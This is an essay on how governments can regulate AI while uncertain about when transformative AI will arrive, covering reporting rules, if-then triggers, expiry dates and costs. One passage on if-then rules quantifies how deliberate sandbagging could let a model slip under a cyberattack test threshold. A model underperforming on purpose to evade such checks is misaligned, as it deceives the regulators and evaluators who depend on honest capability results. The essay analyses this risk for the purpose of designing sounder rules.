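Even in 2024, Ball was open to some early rules. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general". He supported SB 53 the following year, and told Wiblin that governments "can do small things now" but did not yet know enough for "big ambitious steps". He thought a democratic government should mostly react to what people want, but that governments were best placed to deal with unlikely catastrophes because markets and insurance would not handle them efficiently.

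By June 2026, he was more concerned about what happens before a model's release. He expected companies to make their most important decisions while using new models internally, especially to improve AI. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss these decisions. This weakens the case he made in 2024, since lawmakers can't react to evidence they never see. He also worried that intelligence agencies would secretly test models the public had never heard of, using standards nobody could discuss.

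### Will the evidence arrive in time?

Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, and an analogy in his essay for Forethought helps explain why. Some hikers see a mountain whose peak rises through a cloud. As they climb, a faint haze slowly thickens until they can see only 10 metres ahead. They were certainly outside the cloud at the start, but they can't say exactly when they entered it. They had sensibly roped themselves together for the climb through it. A legislature waiting for proof that transformative AI has arrived may face the same difficulty, with each month's evidence only slightly stronger than the last.

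Leicht finds no good earlier signal. A government could watch where companies build data centres, but the same chips can train many kinds of AI, so it would learn little about the next models. It could wait for effects on employment or economic growth, but a small improvement might turn a model that almost can automate AI research into one that can. By the time the effects appeared in the statistics, the most dangerous period might be over.

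Ord's claim is more convincing about transformative AI as a whole than about particular dangers. People could see that Mythos could find software flaws without first settling when AI would transform civilisation. A government can wait for evidence on cyberattacks because tests can reveal the ability before criminals have it. It has less reason to expect a clear warning that a model is about to speed up AI research enormously, particularly if only the company can see the warning signs.

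Waiting for evidence also requires someone to collect it. If no law makes companies report what their models can do and no official knows how to test them, a government may learn very little from five years of waiting.

### Radical optionality

In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate well later. They think there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, though what it will be like is very uncertain, and they expect the institutions needed to regulate it to take years to build.

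Their proposals include:

- Companies report test results and security measures to the government. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and never completed, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months.
- Employees can tell a federal agency about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if the company has broken no law.
- Independent auditors check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.
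- Governments pay for more testing of models and hire more specialists than they currently need. A reserve of outside experts could help in an emergency.
- Officials write detailed security standards for AI companies, and may require them in government contracts.

"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on such preparations. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money a thousand times over.

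This calculation leaves out how much the measure would help. In the earlier example, a rule that removed 5% of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe was worth $25 billion. A programme with a 5% chance of achieving that is worth $1.25 billion, enough to pay 500 specialists $400,000 a year each for about six years. That is a large budget, but far from unlimited. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same programme is worth $500 billion. The case for almost unlimited spending therefore depends on counting the largest possible losses, as the most expansive arguments for regulation do.

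Winter and Bullock don't need such a strong claim. Good testing and well-paid officials cost little compared with the sums at stake, even on the smaller estimate. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, so the United States could spend far more before it had to worry about limits.

A harder problem is that even a well-prepared agency may lack the power to act on what it knows. Winter and Bullock avoid recommending broader emergency powers because a president could use them to punish a company over a political disagreement. But without some legal power, an agency that finds a dangerous model can only warn people and hope for action from Congress, which passed just 27 bills that became law in 2023. The June order shows that the president may find a legal power to use anyway, which is a reason to write a narrow one in advance,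 with a clear test for using it and review by a judge.

Winter and Bullock accept that a government with more regulators could find more reasons to regulate, and would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Their best reply to this concern is that uninformed officials can be heavy-handed too. Officials who had been testing Fable for a year might have told Anthropic to fix one flaw instead of forcing it to withdraw the whole model.

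### Policies that help whatever the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to get better at changing policy when new evidence appears. They reject restrictions on AI development, but a legislature could still do a lot while following their advice.

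Protecting AI models against theft is worthwhile whether or not advanced AI arrives early. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to the US Senate in 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. A company that fixes this protects valuable property and also makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a dangerous model. A 2024 opinion piece in TIME that took early AGI very seriously agreed with the sceptics that security rules and government access to information would be sensible even if AGI were impossible.

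A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor asked why a policy should have to be good only when the risk is negligible, and not also when it is high. Teaching children to recognise AI-generated pictures may be worthwhile in any case, but it would do little to stop a superintelligence from escaping control. A policy meant to cover the whole range of risk estimates should do some good at both ends.

The requirement that a policy be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible also seems too strict. People sensibly buy fire extinguishers because they aren't sure their building is safe, even though an extinguisher would be a waste of money in a building that can't burn. A government that applied this requirement to all protection would never buy insurance. The test is a good way to find measures that sceptics and worried people can both support, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a measure.

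It may also be hard to win support for such measures. Leicht thinks advocates sound unconvincing when they call AI the biggest danger in history and then ask for a reporting requirement. A politician who wants to lead on the issue would prefer a solution that matches the size of the problem.

### If-then rules

An if-then rule lets lawmakers agree now on stronger measures that take effect only if a stated trigger occurs. In the formula, this keeps the extra cost of acting now low and makes a late response less likely.

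President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 contains a trigger of this kind. It came after a delay, because Trump had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May, according to Roll Call (2026). The process has these steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and have 60 days to do it, according to the text from the White House.
2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
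3. If a model reaches that score, the government asks the developer for early access for up to 30 days, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains.
4. The developer decides whether to agree, because the reviews are voluntary.

Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the government fears most, but it also lets officials widen or narrow the reviews without telling the public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns. An if-then rule is useful only if officials define the condition before they want to act on it. The government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models on 12 June, before the agencies' 1 August deadline for preparing the test.

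Even a finished trigger can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a test contains 100 simulated cyberattacks and the rule applies to any model that succeeds in at least 50. A model that succeeds in 55% of such attacks on average has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. If its developer trains it to deliberately fail one in ten of the attacks it could complete, its success rate drops to 49.5%, and it has an even chance of escaping the rule. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and Leicht doubts that current tests are good enough to prevent it.

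Lowering the trigger to 40 attacks would cut the sandbagging model's chance of escaping the rule to about 2%. But a weaker model with a true success rate of 35% would have roughly a 17% chance of triggering the rule by luck, up from about 0.1%. Companies would probably press for the higher threshold.

A rule's trigger must also allow for AI progress while the government responds. If a measured ability doubles every four months and safeguards take six months to introduce, the ability will nearly triple in that time. The trigger should then be set at about a third of the level officials consider dangerous. If it were set at the dangerous level, the safeguards would arrive six months too late.

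A vaguer trigger, such as the judgement of an expert panel, is harder to cheat, but companies can't predict when it will apply. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. His objections are serious, but a law that applies immediately must also define which models it covers, and companies can try to stay outside that definition. An if-then rule at least gives officials time to improve the test before much depends on it.

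### Expiry dates and second thoughts

A legislature can also make an early rule easier to undo by setting it to expire unless renewed, or by ordering a review after a fixed period. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed to override state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The year before, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation, which in an earlier version would have lasted ten years. Supporters and opponents of regulation can both use an expiry date to limit the damage if they are wrong.

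The drawback of an expiry date is that a useful rule may lapse when it is most needed. On Ord's forecast, a three-year law that Congress passes in 2026 would cover only about half of the risk of advanced AI arriving in the next five years. Congress struggles to pass laws, so it might not renew this one. A review clause is safer in this respect because the rule stays in force while lawmakers reconsider it, but they can ignore the review.

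Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update a law's technical definitions. An agency can change a threshold much faster than a legislature can pass a new law. But voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature, and recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much power Congress may give to agencies.

The EU's AI Act is a recent test of whether lawmakers can revise an early rule. Its duties for many high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but in spring 2026 Transformer reported that EU countries had failed to agree on changes. They later agreed on an amendment, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National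 Law Review (2026).

The EU revised the law in about eight months, which is quick for the EU. This is evidence against the strongest version of the fear that early rules are permanent. But for most of that time, companies didn't know whether the deadline would hold. Those that bet on a delay saved money by postponing work that punctual companies had already paid for. If this happens often, companies will learn to ignore deadlines.

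Postponing a duty is also easier than redesigning it. The delay gave companies more time, which most of them wanted, so it is little evidence of how fast the EU could tighten a rule that proved too weak. Someone worried about early AI might see the delay as a warning that a legislature can weaken a necessary safeguard just before it takes effect.

### What if advanced AI comes very soon?

Jack Clark of Anthropic doubts that cautious preparation is enough. In 2025, he listed measures he had been promoting because they would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. They included independent testing, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, better security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity. He said these would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

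Clark was less sure what to do instead. People who expect AI very soon might try to get politicians' attention by demonstrating a frightening misuse. If the danger did not appear, politicians might ignore the next warning, and the demonstration might give somebody the idea of misusing AI that way.

His doubt exposes a weakness in the middle positions. Protection against early AI has to work if AI comes early, and a programme that needs ten years to train inspectors won't help much in that case. Someone who chooses measures because they are cheap and uncontroversial may end up with a set that works well only when there is plenty of time.

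But this doesn't mean a government should take drastic action on a small chance of early arrival. Suppose cheap preparations cost $1 billion and remove 1% of the risk, while a halt costs $1 trillion and removes half of it. Assume again that early arrival has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. If the chance of early arrival is 5%, the preparations prevent $5 billion in expected losses, which is more than they cost, while the halt prevents $250 billion, which is less than it costs. The halt breaks even at a 20% chance of early arrival, assuming that a later halt would come too late. Clark's doubt therefore matters most to people who think early arrival is fairly likely. Those who think it is only a modest possibility can accept that cheap measures might fail and still be right to choose them.

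Governments can also choose the measures that work fastest. A company can report dangerous test results within days, and an agency can borrow experts sooner than it can train them. A government could begin many of the measures listed in *Radical Optionality* within a year if it treated them as urgent.

### Cost and reversibility

The table ranks the main options roughly from the cheapest and easiest to undo to the most expensive and hardest.

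| Measure | Main cost | What happens if it proves to be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and whistleblower protection | Staff time, and some risk of leaks | Lawmakers repeal it and companies lose very little |
| Government testing and expertise | Public money | The government cuts the budget, but cannot recover what it spent |
| Security requirements | Equipment, and slower work inside companies | Companies relax their controls, but keep some benefit from better security |
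| Independent audits | Fees, and outsiders' access to secrets | The audits stop, though auditors may lobby to keep them |
| Power to block a model that fails a test | Delay to that model | Officials or a judge can lift the block |
| A licence for every frontier model | Delay to all new models, and less competition | Companies that already have licences may resist repeal |
| A halt to frontier development | The lost benefits of AI, and perhaps a lost lead | Work can resume, but nobody gets the time back |

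A rule's cost doesn't always predict how hard it is to reverse. The June order disrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet the government reversed the order in 18 days. A licensing agency might cost far less in its first 18 days and last for decades. A cheap rule that gives some people a reason to defend it may be harder to remove than an expensive emergency measure that everyone dislikes.

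Inaction can be irreversible too, because nobody can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. A short delay for testing is much easier to undo, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.
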